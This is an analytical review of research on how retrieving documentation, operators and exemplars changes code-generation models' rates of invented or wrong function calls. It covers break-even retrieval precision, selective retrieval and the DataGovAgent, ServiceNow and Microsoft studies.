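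Specifications are also less effective when a task needs several functions. Zhang and colleagues documented every necessary function in the prompt, and their tasks for the recent libraries ndonnx and numba-cuda needed an average of 4.6 and 6.7 functions respectively. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, passed all the tests in a single attempt.

| Library | No documentation | Every needed function documented |
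|---|---|---|
| numba-cuda | 30% | 39% |
| ndonnx | 27% | 38% |

Part of the success without documentation came from programs that avoided the library and did the work in ordinary code.

In one case, the smaller DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B failed to multiply every element of an array by a number. The prompt described `ndonnx.multiply`, including the rule that at least one input must be an ndonnx array, and `ndonnx.asarray`, which converts ordinary arrays. The model called `multiply` on the raw input without first calling `asarray`, so the program stopped with an error. The prompt named both functions but left the model to work out the order of the steps.

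*Learning from Execution*, from April 2026, also describes how models given all the necessary documentation still call functions it does not contain and mishandle passing one function's output to the next. An exemplar that joins two operators would show the missing step, such as converting the product numbers from `pdf_to_table` to whole numbers before calling `similarity_dedup`. Zhang and colleagues instead trained small models on thousands of automatically generated and tested programs that use the library, which raised pass rates by 14 to 32 points over the same models without training or documentation. A company would have to repeat this training as its operators change, but it can correct a library entry at any time.

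## What happens when the wrong operator is retrieved

If the search for the near-duplicate task returns only the entry for `exact_dedup`, a model that follows its prompt will call that operator, and the code will run but leave record 31 in the table. Without retrieval, the model might have called `drop_near_duplicates`, which doesn't exist, and the resulting error would have exposed the mistake. Patil and colleagues saw this kind of substitution in 2023, when a simple search reduced GPT-4's calls to nonexistent functions but more than doubled its wrong calls to real ones.

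Retrieving the wrong operator can also cause an error in a call that the model would have written correctly without retrieval, so the harm depends on which calls the model can already write correctly.

### A search with a fixed error rate

In 2024, Jain and colleagues measured this harm on the CloudAPIBench tasks by controlling how often the search succeeded. The model first drafted a call, which a keyword search used as its query. The researchers adjusted the search results to include the right function for a chosen share of tasks, called the retrieval precision. The model then tried again with the retrieved description and specification in its prompt. The models are now old, but few later tests isolate the effect so well.

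The table shows the share of valid calls without retrieval and with one retrieved entry. Retrieval precision was 50%, so half the prompts with an entry described the wrong function.

| Model | Frequent functions | Rare functions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.39% → 67.32% | 11.61% → 46.07% | 41.80% → 54.50% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.80% → 61.95% | 12.36% → 46.44% | 46.95% → 53.86% |
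| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% → 69.76% | 24.72% → 49.44% | 53.70% → 58.36% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 87.80% → 70.24% | 32.21% → 44.19% | 59.49% → 57.40% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% → 69.27% | 34.83% → 51.31% | 61.58% → 60.29% |
| GPT-4o | 93.66% → 54.63% | 38.58% → 47.94% | 66.40% → 51.45% |

With retrieval, every model got worse on frequent functions and better on rare ones. Overall, retrieval helped the three weakest models and hurt the three strongest, GPT-4o the most.

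These losses may include calls to real functions. If GPT-4o read the wrong entry and called that function correctly, the call counted as a failure, just as a call to an invented function would. The paper calls all such failures hallucinations and does not break them down by type after retrieval. Many were probably calls to the wrong real function, because the prompt told the model to use the entry as a reference.

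### The break-even point

How good does a search have to be before it helps? Let $r$ be the valid invocation rate without retrieval, $a$ the rate when the prompt contains the right entry, and $b$ the rate when it contains a wrong one. With retrieval precision $p$, the model's overall rate is $pa + (1-p)b$. Retrieval breaks even when this equals $r$, which gives

$$p = \frac{r - b}{a - b} = \frac{r - b}{(r - b) + (a - r)}$$

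In the second form, $r - b$ is the loss from a wrong entry and $a - r$ is the gain from the right one, so the break-even precision is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

For StarCoder2-3B on frequent functions, $r$ is 84.39%. The result at 50% precision is the average of $a$ and $b$, so $a + b = 2 \times 67.32 = 134.64$. Supposing that the model writes a valid call 95% of the time with the right entry, $b$ is about 40% and

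$$p = \frac{84.39 - 39.64}{95 - 39.64} \approx 0.81$$

This agrees with the experiment, in which retrieval matched the model's unaided rate on frequent functions only when precision was above 80%. The break-even precision depends on the assumed value of $a$, and would be 88% if $a$ were 90% and 76% if $a$ were 100%.

For rare functions, $a + b$ is 92.14, so $a$ can be at most 92.14%, in which case $b$ is zero. The break-even precision is then 11.61 / 92.14, or about 13%, and any lower value of $a$ reduces it. A search that finds the right entry one time in seven is therefore good enough. StarCoder2-3B got only 11.61% of rare functions right without retrieval, so a wrong entry could lower its score by at most 11.61 points, while the right entry could raise it by several times as much.

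GPT-4o already knew more of the functions, so a wrong entry could do it more harm. If $a$ is again 95%, its break-even precision is 40% for rare functions, 80% for those of medium frequency and 98% for frequent ones. Even if the right entry always led to a valid call, break-even precision for frequent functions would be 93%. Assuming the right entry did no harm, the same arithmetic implies that GPT-4o made a valid call in only 9 to 16% of cases where the prompt held a wrong entry for a frequent function, compared with about 40% for StarCoder2-3B. A likely reason is that GPT-4o was trained to follow instructions and StarCoder2-3B was not.

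Many real searches would miss these thresholds. In the ServiceNow test, the trained re-ranker put the right function in its top five in 68.6% of cases. Adding such search results to every prompt could easily do more harm than good for functions that a model knows well.

A company's private operators are different, because a model has almost no chance of calling `similarity_dedup` correctly without having seen it. With $r$ near zero, any search that sometimes finds the operator raises the share of valid calls. It may not raise task success, because the model may solve the task with a loop of its own, and a wrong operator could lead it away from that. Even when Zhang and colleagues supplied every needed specification, DeepSeek-V3's success on one library rose by only 9 points. If a wrong entry lowered success by 9 points too, the search would have to be right half the time to break even.

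### One result or several

Returning several entries reduces the harm from retrieving a wrong one. Jain and colleagues kept retrieval precision at 50% and varied the number of entries. On frequent functions, StarCoder2-3B's valid calls fell sharply with one entry and partly recovered with two or more. On rare functions, any number of entries helped. They suggest that a single wrong entry is especially harmful when it conflicts with what the model has already learned. The model may treat several entries more like a list to choose from.

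In practice, a longer list also raises precision because the right operator is more likely to be on it. The experiment held precision fixed, so it left out this benefit.

The results are the opposite for working code. *SRACG* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a system that retrieves solved programming exercises as exemplars. Most of the seven models tested did best with one exemplar, and adding one to four others often lowered the share of programs that passed their tests. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) tested skills, packages of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Even though the right skill was always available, adding two, four or eight similar but unsuitable ones lowered task success for every model. The drop was larger when the prompt contained the full text of every skill than when the agent saw the details in stages.

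The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if the model uses specifications to choose an operator and exemplars as code to copy. Several specifications give it a choice at about 95 tokens each, whereas several long exemplars give it competing code to copy. For the near-duplicate task, a reasonable prompt would contain the descriptions and specifications of the top three operators but the full code of only the first. No study here tested exactly that combination.

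### Searching only when the model seems not to know

If the harm comes mostly from functions the model already knows, the system can skip retrieval for those. This is called selective retrieval, and Jain and colleagues tried two ways of deciding when to search.

With an index lookup, the model drafts a call and a program checks whether the function's name is in a list of all real functions. If it is, the draft stands. If not, the program runs the search and the model tries again. With a search at 50% precision, 85.37% of StarCoder2-3B's calls on frequent functions were valid, slightly above its unaided 84.39%. On rare functions, 35.96% were valid, compared with 46.07% when the program always searched. The lookup missed cases where the model had drafted the wrong real function, or the right one with wrong arguments.

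The second method uses the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a name. For example, if the model writes `drop_near_duplicates` as `drop` (0.95), `_near` (0.35) and `_duplicates` (0.90), the method takes the lowest probability, 0.35, as the model's confidence in the name, and searches if that is below a threshold. The average, 0.73, would partly hide the doubtful token. The method ignores the arguments because low probabilities there may only mean that many values, such as different file names, are acceptable.

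Raising the threshold triggers more searches. For StarCoder2-3B, this steadily improved calls to rare functions and barely changed calls to frequent ones, until wrong entries began to make results worse. The best thresholds were about 0.7 to 0.8.

The combined method searches if either check fails, with the threshold at 0.8. The search still had a precision of only 50%.

| Model | All tasks, no retrieval | Always search | Combined method | Share of frequent-function tasks searched | Share of rare-function tasks searched |
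|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.95% | 53.86% | 63.34% | 21% | 74% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 53.70% | 58.36% | 63.34% | 21% | 70% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 59.49% | 57.40% | 66.40% | 15% | 66% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 61.58% | 60.29% | 69.61% | 20% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 66.40% | 51.45% | 74.60% | 3% | 51% |

The combined method was best for every model, although it lowered DeepSeekCoder-33B's score on frequent functions by 3.4 points. The model also has to generate its answer twice whenever a search runs, which matters for tools that must respond as a developer types.

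The table below shows what each check would do with four drafts for the near-duplicate task.

| The model's draft | Index lookup | Confidence check |
|---|---|---|
| `drop_near_duplicates`, with an unsure name | searches | searches |
| `drop_near_duplicates`, with a confident name | searches | does not search |
| `drop_duplicates`, with a confident name | does not search | does not search |
| `similarity_dedup` without the id column, with a confident name | does not search | does not search |

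GPT-4o's unaided calls failed on 164 of the 267 rare-function tasks, but the combined method searched on only 135 tasks. By this rough count, at least 29 wrong drafts, more than one in six, passed both checks and triggered no search.

The third row is the most worrying for a company. A model that has never seen `similarity_dedup` will often call a familiar public function instead, possibly with high confidence. `drop_duplicates` is in the index of real pandas functions, so the lookup doesn't trigger a search either. An index of only the company's operators would trigger a search here, but also for every legitimate pandas call. Searching every time is safer for tasks that are likely to need a private operator.

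### Using test runs as the signal

Wang and colleagues estimate the model's confidence from disagreement among its programs instead of from its probabilities. For each exercise, the model writes 100 programs and a shared set of tests. The system runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass, so 60 programs that pass the same 70 tests score 4,200. The highest score is the system's confidence in the model. The system retrieves an exemplar for the third of exercises with the lowest confidence.

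The researchers measured the share of programs that passed a separate set of tests on HumanEval+, a collection of short Python exercises. They did not count invented functions, which are rarely the main difficulty in such exercises.

| Model | No retrieval | Best match added every time | Selective system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.82% | 56.21% | 66.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.80% | 80.22% | 85.97% |

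The selective system also chooses exemplars that resemble the model's usual coding style and adds a written explanation of each. With those changes but no selection, DeepSeek-V3 reached 82.11%, still slightly worse than without retrieval.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the first character in a string that never repeats. Without retrieval, it counts the characters and gets the right answer. When the search retrieves a program that returns the first character that *does* repeat, the model instead writes code that always returns the first character of the string. The code is valid Python, so neither a name lookup nor a test for crashes would detect the mistake.

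Computing the signal requires writing 100 programs, which takes far more computation than a search. Because the system always searches for one third of tasks, it searches just as often for a model that can solve every task as for one that can solve none. If a model misinterprets a request the same way every time, its programs and tests will also agree with each other. For example, if all 100 programs for the near-duplicate task called `drop_duplicates`, and the tests checked only exact copies, the system would record high confidence.

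### Measuring a model's knowledge in advance

Another approach is to examine the model before anyone uses it. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, did this for pandapower, a Python library that simulates electricity grids. They turned the documentation of its 275 public functions and classes into 2,080 questions that tested whether a model could:

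- tell a real function name from invented ones,
- recall the function's full name and required parameters,
- answer multiple-choice questions about its purpose and parameters,
- write a short program that uses it and runs.

Eight of the nine open models with at least 7 billion parameters scored above 0.90 on the multiple-choice questions, but none reached 0.50 on writing programs, and the best score for recognising real names was 0.536. The models mostly knew what the functions were for, but not their names or how to call them, and this kind of gap leads to invented functions. Two engineers labelled 100 failed programs from the study by hand and found that nearly half of the programs called a function, attribute or import path that does not exist.

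When a request arrives, a separate ranking program predicts the ten functions it is most likely to need. The system then decides which pieces of documentation to include for each one, with higher priority for pieces that cover the model's weak points. The gap for each kind of knowledge is

$$\text{gap} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{0.5 - s}{0.5}\right)$$

where $s$ is the model's score on that function's questions. A model that scores 0.2 on using a function and 0.9 on its purpose has gaps of 0.6 and 0, so the system favours an example over a description. It multiplies the gap by the predicted need for the function and by fixed weights, and fills the available space with the highest-priority pieces. It also sets a minimum priority for functions that the request clearly calls for.

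The test had 2,000 grid-analysis tasks, and a program succeeded if it ran and returned the right number. The results are averages over ten open models on their first attempt.

| Added to the prompt | Task success | Average prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8% | 182 |
| Function names only | 9.0% | 248 |
| Results of a BM25 search | 11.0% | 4,189 |
| Selected pieces for the predicted functions | 36.7% | 1,451 |
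| All documentation for the predicted functions | 38.1% | 3,513 |

An embedding search scored 12.1%, little better than BM25. Both searches filled the prompt with documentation, much of it probably for functions the task did not need. The selective system also had curated notes on pandapower's result tables and types of analysis, so better selection may not explain its whole lead.

Providing names alone sometimes lowered the success rate, from 13.45% to 4.20% for Llama-3.1-405B and from 14.05% to 9.65% for GPT-OSS-120B, while several medium-sized Qwen models improved.

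The advance measurements mattered less than predicting which functions the request needed. When Wu and colleagues treated the model as having the largest possible gap for every function, average success on three models changed by at most 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. They describe the measurements as useful for diagnosis and for deciding what to include, but not as a proven source of accuracy.

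A smaller test on a second grid simulator, OpenDSS, shows that checking in advance which names a model knows can backfire. Qwen2.5-32B correctly recalled 72 of 76 names when asked about them one at a time, so the system left most of the names and specifications out of its prompts. But the model often failed to recall them while writing a whole program. In 17 of 18 programs for controlling grid devices, it called something that does not exist, such as `Tap` instead of `TapNumber`. With a plain embedding search that supplied much more documentation, it did so in six of the 18.

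The researchers then made the system prioritize the name and specification of every function a request needed, regardless of earlier scores. All 18 programs ran. Success over the full set of 90 OpenDSS tasks rose from 16% to 41%, though the plain search still did better at 67%. They recommend starting a new library with broad retrieval and switching to selective retrieval only after it has matched broad retrieval on complete programs.

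### Checking what the search returned

A system can also search every time and then judge the results. *Beyond "What to Retrieve"* presents OpenCoder, which gives each retrieved item an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. A higher score lowers the item's rank, and the system drops the bottom 30% from each source before building the prompt. In tests, a randomly chosen wrongly retrieved function had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one about 74% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 79% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where guessing would give 50%.

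The evidence is limited because only 26 tasks per model involved a project's own functions. Filtering cannot restore a function that the search never found.

OpenCoder's uncertainty scores may not explain its gains. With GPT-4o mini, it produced correct final programs on 78% of 32 tasks, compared with 56% for ordinary retrieval. A simpler system that skipped the scores, but ran the tests and let the model repair failures, also reached 78%. With Gemini, the simpler system reached 84% and OpenCoder 78%, though a difference of two tasks is weak evidence. On ten further tasks with incomplete project code, the simpler system solved all ten with both models, while OpenCoder solved four with GPT-4o mini and eight with Gemini. Its uncertainty filter may have discarded the little useful material available.

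Confidence signals may also transfer poorly between models. In a ten-task check, uncertainty predicted failed programs well for Gemini, but GPT-4o mini's more uncertain programs were more often correct. Ten tasks are too few to establish this difference, but a threshold like 0.8 would need testing on each new model.

Ravuri (2026), in *RCL*, looks for missing functions instead of wrong ones. The program first reads the code around the place where the new code will go and lists the company functions that it connects to. Coverage is the share of those functions that the search returned. Novelty estimates how unlikely the model is to know the missing ones. The confidence is then

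$$C = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{novelty})$$

If the code needs three functions and the search finds two, coverage is 0.67. If the missing function has a novelty of 0.9, confidence is 0.07, which would trigger a second search for that function. If it has a common name and a novelty of 0.1, confidence is 0.6. The method would have little information to use when a script starts from a blank file, as in the near-duplicate task, because there is no surrounding code to read.

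Ravuri's pilot is one of the few tests to count invented functions directly with a 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across nine requests, the model made 10 calls to non-existent functions with ordinary retrieval, 10 with a longer list of results and seven with a targeted second search. The second search ran for only three requests, and on those the count fell from seven with ordinary retrieval to three. The other six requests had identical prompts in both conditions, and their count rose from three to four by chance. The result is encouraging but could easily change in a larger test.

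An outdated entry is harder to spot, because it describes the right function. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, collected 17 helper functions from five Python projects whose specifications had changed between two versions of the code. They gave models either the current or the old version without saying which. With the old version alone, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote an outdated call for 15 of the 17 functions and GPT-4.1 mini for 13. Neither model wrote any outdated calls with the current version or with nothing retrieved, but with nothing retrieved only one completion in 17 was right.

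Adding the current version beside the old one prevented most of the outdated calls, and the order of the two made no difference. The prompt told the models to use the retrieved code, so the rates of outdated calls are a worst case. They still suggest that a model will rarely reject an old entry on its own, and that a company should delete outdated entries from its search index as soon as an operator changes.

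### Whether current models still follow irrelevant entries

Most of these experiments used small or old models. *ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on maths problems that came with small Python tools. It gave them either only the right tools, the right tools plus five others from the same branch of maths, or only the five others.

| Model | Right tools only | Right tools plus five others | Five others only |
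|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

The strong models lost less than one point even when every tool was unsuitable. Claude used a tool on 66% of the problems when it had suitable tools and on 15% when it had only unsuitable ones, so it seems to have noticed that they did not fit. GPT-5 hardly used tools. But these models could solve the problems without any tools, so $r$ in the break-even formula was already close to 100%. They can't fall back on their own knowledge in the same way when a task depends on a private operator they have never seen.

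Tests with skills come closer to that situation. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) gave agents 86 tasks and added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills to the ones they needed. The share of runs in which the agent loaded no skill rose from 9.2% to 50.8%. Of the skills agents did load, 76 to 89% were right, depending on the model. *Skill-Use* (2026) found a similar pattern with far fewer skills. Most of the drop came between one skill and ten, especially for weaker models, and little changed between ten and 30.

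Irrelevant entries still cause mistakes, but the usual mistake has changed. GPT-4o in 2024 probably called whatever function its prompt described, whereas these agents more often ignore the library. A coding model that ignores the library goes back to writing from memory and may invent functions again. The skill tests did not count invented functions, so how often this happens is unknown.

Entries similar to the right one remain the most dangerous. *SkillCoach* (2026) compared 50 unrelated skills with 50 from the same field and 50 that closely resembled the right one. The worst confusions were between similar skills, such as two versions of a compliance checker or scripts whose conditions of use differ in one small detail. Stronger models coped better as the library grew but still made mistakes. Most models correctly declined to use a skill when none applied.

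The company's library has two similar operators, `exact_dedup` and `similarity_dedup`, so the line "For exact copies only, use exact_dedup" may prevent the wrong call more effectively than a higher confidence threshold.

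## A library-backed system tested with and without retrieval

Liu and colleagues published DataGovAgent, their data-cleaning system, in December 2025. They tested it with and without its operator library and concluded that retrieval is essential for reducing hallucinations. However, they measured how often programs ran and how often tasks succeeded, and did not count invented functions. Researchers at ServiceNow and Microsoft did count them, but in simpler kinds of programs.

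### How DataGovAgent writes an operator

One of the test tasks ends with a step much like the company's near-duplicate filter. The program must drop records with too many symbols, remove extra spaces, replace swear words with asterisks, and then remove records at least 0.9 similar to one another, keeping the one with the smallest id. The order matters because two records that differ only in their swear words become identical after masking. Removing duplicates first could leave both in the table.

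DataGovAgent starts with a planner, in which a language model reads the request, the column names and some sample records, and decides whether the job needs one operator or a pipeline. The planner then gives each step a precondition, which must hold before the step runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. For the near-duplicate step, the precondition might be that every record has a whole-number id and some text, and the postcondition that no two remaining records have a similarity of 0.9 or more.

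Each step's postcondition has to satisfy the next step's precondition. If it doesn't, the planner inserts a small repair step. For example, a type conversion would fix the mismatch between `pdf_to_table` and `similarity_dedup`. At this stage the plan contains only abstract step names, such as "Remove Duplicates".

The executor then searches the library once for each step, comparing the step's goal with the operators' descriptions and keeping the most similar ones, typically four. The published prompt for this choice always requires exactly that number, so the model must name four operators even if the library has none for near-duplicates. The only place to note that none of them fits is the free-text field for the model's reasons. The researchers note that the published prompts cover only part of the system, so the full version may handle this case differently.

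DataGovAgent puts the descriptions and code of the operators it finds into the prompt as examples, and the model writes a new operator for the task instead of calling an existing one. `similarity_dedup` would therefore serve only as a pattern. The new operator can follow rules that the library's version lacks, but it can also contain a pandas method that does not exist.

Finally, the evaluator runs the new operator in a sandbox. If the run fails, the model receives the faulty code, the error message, the stack trace (the list of calls that led to the error) and any condition the output violated. It also gets a suggested fix, such as checking a date column for empty values before converting it. The cycle repeats until the operator runs and meets its conditions.

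The conditions are used in place of a known answer, so their wording matters. A postcondition about similarity would catch a mistaken call to `drop_duplicates`, but one that required only "no duplicates" would not. The researchers acknowledge that for ambiguous requests the system may produce a pipeline that meets every condition and still does the wrong thing.

### The test tasks

DataGovBench, the researchers' own benchmark, has 100 tasks that need one operator and 50 that need a pipeline. The single-step tasks cover filtering, correcting values, filling gaps, removing duplicates, merging tables and labelling records.

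The researchers built the tasks backwards from clean data. For a task about removing duplicates, for example, they asked a language model to write a program that adds duplicates to a clean table. The damaged table became the input, and the clean one became the known answer. A model also drafted the script that scores each task, and people checked the results.

A program can fail these tasks for many reasons other than invented functions. In the pipeline task above, the reference output masks a strong swear word but leaves "hell" alone, and the request does not say which words to mask. In a gap-filling task, the program must estimate missing values from the three most similar customers. The table includes a customer number, and a program that uses it to measure similarity can pick different customers from one that ignores it. Even if both programs call only real functions, only one would match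 the reference.

The success rate also includes tasks that don't meet the paper's definition of success, which is fully achieving the task's goal. The paper separately reports an average score, with each task earning between 0 and 1. DataGovAgent's success rate was 64%, so its average score would be at least 0.64 if every success had earned the full score. The average was 0.55, so some of the successes must have been only partly right, and their average score was at most 0.87.

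### What changed without retrieval

To see what retrieval and the planner each contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time and reran the 100 single-step tasks with GPT-5 (an experiment called an ablation). The table also includes GPT-5 alone, with one attempt per task, and two general-purpose agent systems that used GPT-5. A round is one cycle of writing, running and evaluating code.

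| System | Task success rate | Runnable rate | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataGovAgent, complete | 64% | 88% | 2.14 |
| DataGovAgent without retrieval | 49% | 65% | 5.20 |
| DataGovAgent without the planner | 38% | 51% | 8.75 |
| GPT-5 alone | 49% | 81% | one attempt |
| ChatDev | 43% | 69% | 14.47 |
| CAMEL | 34% | 92% | 4.50 |

Retrieval appears to add 15 points to the success rate. With 100 tasks per version, and treating the two sets of runs as independent, the standard error of that difference is

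$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{100} + \frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{100}} \approx 0.069$$

or about 7 points. The 95% range runs from roughly 1 to 29 points, so retrieval probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Both versions attempted the same tasks, which usually makes the comparison more precise. If 45 tasks succeeded in both versions, 19 only with retrieval and 4 only without it, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points. Results for each task would show the actual overlap, and repeated runs would show how much the scores vary by chance.

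The evidence is stronger for the runnable rate, which rose by 23 points with a standard error of about 6. Retrieval helped almost entirely by getting more code to run. Of the programs that ran, 64 of 88 (73%) succeeded with retrieval and 49 of 65 (75%) without it. The paper presents this ratio as a strength of DataGovAgent, since it was 62% for ChatDev and 37% for CAMEL, but retrieval did not improve it.

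CAMEL had the highest runnable rate in the table but the lowest success rate, so a high runnable rate doesn't mean the programs are correct.

### Whether retrieval reduced invented functions

The 23-point rise in the runnable rate could come from fewer invented functions, but also from fewer misspelled column names, missing imports or wrong file paths. DataGovAgent's repair prompt lists mismatched field names and import errors as typical faults, and an example that reads the same kind of file could prevent both.

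A more basic problem with the comparison is that, according to the paper, the executor in the version without retrieval worked only from the abstract operator name that the planner supplied. For the near-duplicate task, that name might be "Remove Duplicates", which leaves out the threshold of 0.9 and the rule about the smallest id. A model given only this name would have to guess both. The repair messages include some wider task context, which may explain why the model recovered in many cases, but only after more rounds.

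The results for GPT-5 alone support this explanation. With the whole request, one attempt and no library, it reached the same 49% success rate as DataGovAgent without retrieval, and its runnable rate was 16 points higher. The planner and repair loop should have made the agent better than a single attempt, so something must have held back the version without retrieval, most likely the shortened instructions. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from the exemplars making up for information that the planner had removed.

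The complete system's runnable rate was only 7 points higher than that of GPT-5 alone, with a standard error of about 5 points. Even if the whole gain were real, it would be the combined effect of the planner, the exemplars and the repair loop.

GPT-4o gained more from the system than GPT-5 did. Alone, it succeeded on 41% of the single-step tasks, and 56% of its programs ran. Inside DataGovAgent, those figures rose to 63% and 89%, almost the same as GPT-5's. GPT-4o probably made more errors that the exemplars and the repair loop could fix. The system also used about 23,700 tokens per task, compared with 555 for GPT-4o alone.

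The researchers did not run the ablation on the 50 pipeline tasks, where the complete system had mixed results. With GPT-5, it succeeded on 60% of them, compared with 46% for GPT-5 alone, and its average score was twice as high. But fewer of its programs ran, 74% compared with 86%. With GPT-4o, 50% of programs ran with or without the system. These differences are only a few tasks out of 50, but there is no sign that the library prevented crashes in longer programs.

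DataGovBench's first two authors, Zhou Liu and Zhaoyang Han, also worked on DataFlow, the library of nearly 200 operators by Liang and colleagues. One of the benchmark's tasks tells the model to label the sentiment of texts using "LLMserving", and DataFlow has a component called LLM Serving for calling language models. A model without access to the library is unlikely to know how to use it. This is realistic for a company with private code, but it favours the version with retrieval. If the library also contains operators for the benchmark's other tasks, an exemplar could come close to the answer, as in the documentation tests by Chen and colleagues. Tasks written by someone who had never seen the library would be a better test.

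The researchers could probably settle the question about inventions with data they already have. The sandbox captures the error message from every failed run, and Python's messages differ for a missing function, a missing package and an unknown argument. Counting these messages in the first round, with and without retrieval, would show how many inventions the exemplars prevented. The final runnable rate can't show this because the repair loop may already have removed some inventions.

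### ServiceNow's catalogue of workflow steps

In April 2024, two researchers at ServiceNow, the company whose Script Includes appeared in the earlier search tests, published a direct count of invented items. Their paper, *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Béchard and Marquez Ayala, 2024), describes a system that turns a plain-language request into a workflow, a series of automated steps. A user might ask for a daily job that goes through all open incident records and emails their owners. The model outputs a structured list of named steps, along with logic such as loops and conditions.

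Every step must come from the catalogue of the customer's own installation, which can contain tens of thousands of steps, including ones the customer has added. Some workflows also name a database table. The researchers could therefore count invented names exactly by checking every step and table name against the catalogue.

They first trained a small search model with 110 million parameters to match requests with steps. Each training pair joined a request to a step that its workflow needed or to one that it did not. With $D$ equal to one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and $Y$ equal to 1 for a needed step and 0 for any other, the training minimised

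$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left(Y D^2 + (1-Y)\,\max\left(0,\; \tfrac{1}{2} - D\right)^2\right)$$

A needed step with a cosine of 0.7 has $D = 0.3$ and a loss of 0.045, so training pulls it closer to the request. An unneeded step with the same cosine has a loss of 0.02, so training pushes it away until its cosine falls below 0.5. The share of needed steps in the top 15 rose from 43% to 74%. An untrained search model more than 40 times as large reached 56%.

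The researchers then trained language models of several sizes to write workflows, using about 2,900 examples. One set of models saw only the request, and the other also saw the names of suggested steps and tables. In training, these suggestions included every needed name except those of the most common steps, which the models were expected to memorise. The table gives results for StarCoderBase models on 157 requests written by expert users. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the generated steps overlap with those in a reference workflow.

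| Model size (parameters) | Invented steps, without → with retrieval | Invented tables, without → with | Overlap with reference, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.7% → 7.2% | 19.2% → 4.4% | 0.645 → 0.619 |
| 3 billion | 14.0% → 1.7% | 21.4% → 3.0% | 0.648 → 0.641 |
| 7 billion | 13.7% → 1.9% | 20.6% → 4.2% | 0.669 → 0.672 |
| 15.5 billion | 16.0% → 4.0% | 19.4% → 1.6% | 0.662 → 0.667 |

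This is much better evidence than DataGovAgent's that retrieval reduces inventions, because each comparison uses the same model and training examples. With retrieval, the 7-billion model invented about a seventh as many steps. But its workflows were no closer to the reference, so on this measure the model mostly replaced invented steps with real but wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted a Slack message, but the search failed to return `send_slack_message`, and the model used the common step `send_notification` instead.

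Retrieval did improve the choice of trigger, the event that starts a workflow. With retrieval, the 7-billion-parameter model chose exactly the right trigger for 66% of requests, compared with 55% without it.

The researchers also tested that model on 1,132 workflows from five other installations, where between 7% and 76% of the steps had not occurred in training. With suggestions, 1.8% of the steps and 6.6% of the tables it generated were invented. Without suggestions, the same trained model's rate of invented tables rose to 42.8%, but its rate of invented steps barely changed, at 2.0%.

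The steady rate of invented steps is misleading because, without suggestions, the model fell back on familiar steps from its training, and the overlap with the reference dropped from 0.714 to 0.629. It still invented names, but it used each one rarely and repeated the familiar names often. At one installation, 40% of the 52 different step names the model wrote without suggestions were invented, compared with 13% of the 100 it wrote with suggestions. A low invention rate may therefore only mean that a model avoids the unfamiliar parts of a library.

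If the catalogue is complete, a program could prevent invented names by letting the model write only names from it. Béchard and Marquez Ayala mention this method, known as guided generation, but point out that it does not determine which steps the request calls for. Their deployed system instead marks any step that does not exist and asks the user to correct it.

Neither method is easy to apply to DataGovAgent's task, because a workflow consists mostly of catalogue names, while a Python operator can call anything in the language and its packages and also defines its own names.

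*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of the ServiceNow system with four models on 108 requests, first with ordinary search results and then with suggestions that always included every needed step. The comparison shows roughly how much improving the search could still help. The perfect suggestions raised GPT-4o's similarity to the reference workflow from 70.5 to 74.7 out of 100, and that of the company's own trained model from 77.5 to 78.8. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the models. This paper does not report how many steps the models invented.

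### Microsoft's workflow language

In *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation*, Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024) studied a similar problem at Microsoft, using a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of work. Its programs automate office tasks by calling functions such as `shared_msnweather.TodaysForecast` and then `shared_flowpush.SendEmailNotification`. The study covered about 700 of these functions. GPT-4 wrote a matching request for each user-written program, and the researchers set aside 1,000 pairs for testing.

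They compared GPT-4 using retrieval with a version of Codex, an early OpenAI code model, trained on 67,000 of the pairs. For each new request, GPT-4 received the 5 or 20 pairs with the most similar requests. In some versions, the prompt also contained definitions of the functions in those pairs, with their descriptions and parameters.

The researchers measured the share of programs with at least one made-up function name and, separately, the share with at least one made-up parameter. They left out programs that the parser, which checks syntax, could not read. They published only differences from a baseline, so the actual rates are unknown. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and a minus sign means fewer errors.

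| Change | Made-up function names | Made-up parameters | Programs that do not parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples instead of 5 | −7.34 | −15.17 | −3.37 |
| Definitions added to 5 examples | −4.30 | −20.16 | +2.75 |
| Definitions added to 20 examples | −2.17 | −6.93 | +2.29 |
| GPT-4 with 20 examples and their definitions, instead of trained Codex | +1.70 | +1.11 | −5.30 |
| The same, but with definitions chosen by similarity to the request | +1.21 | +6.76 | −1.43 |

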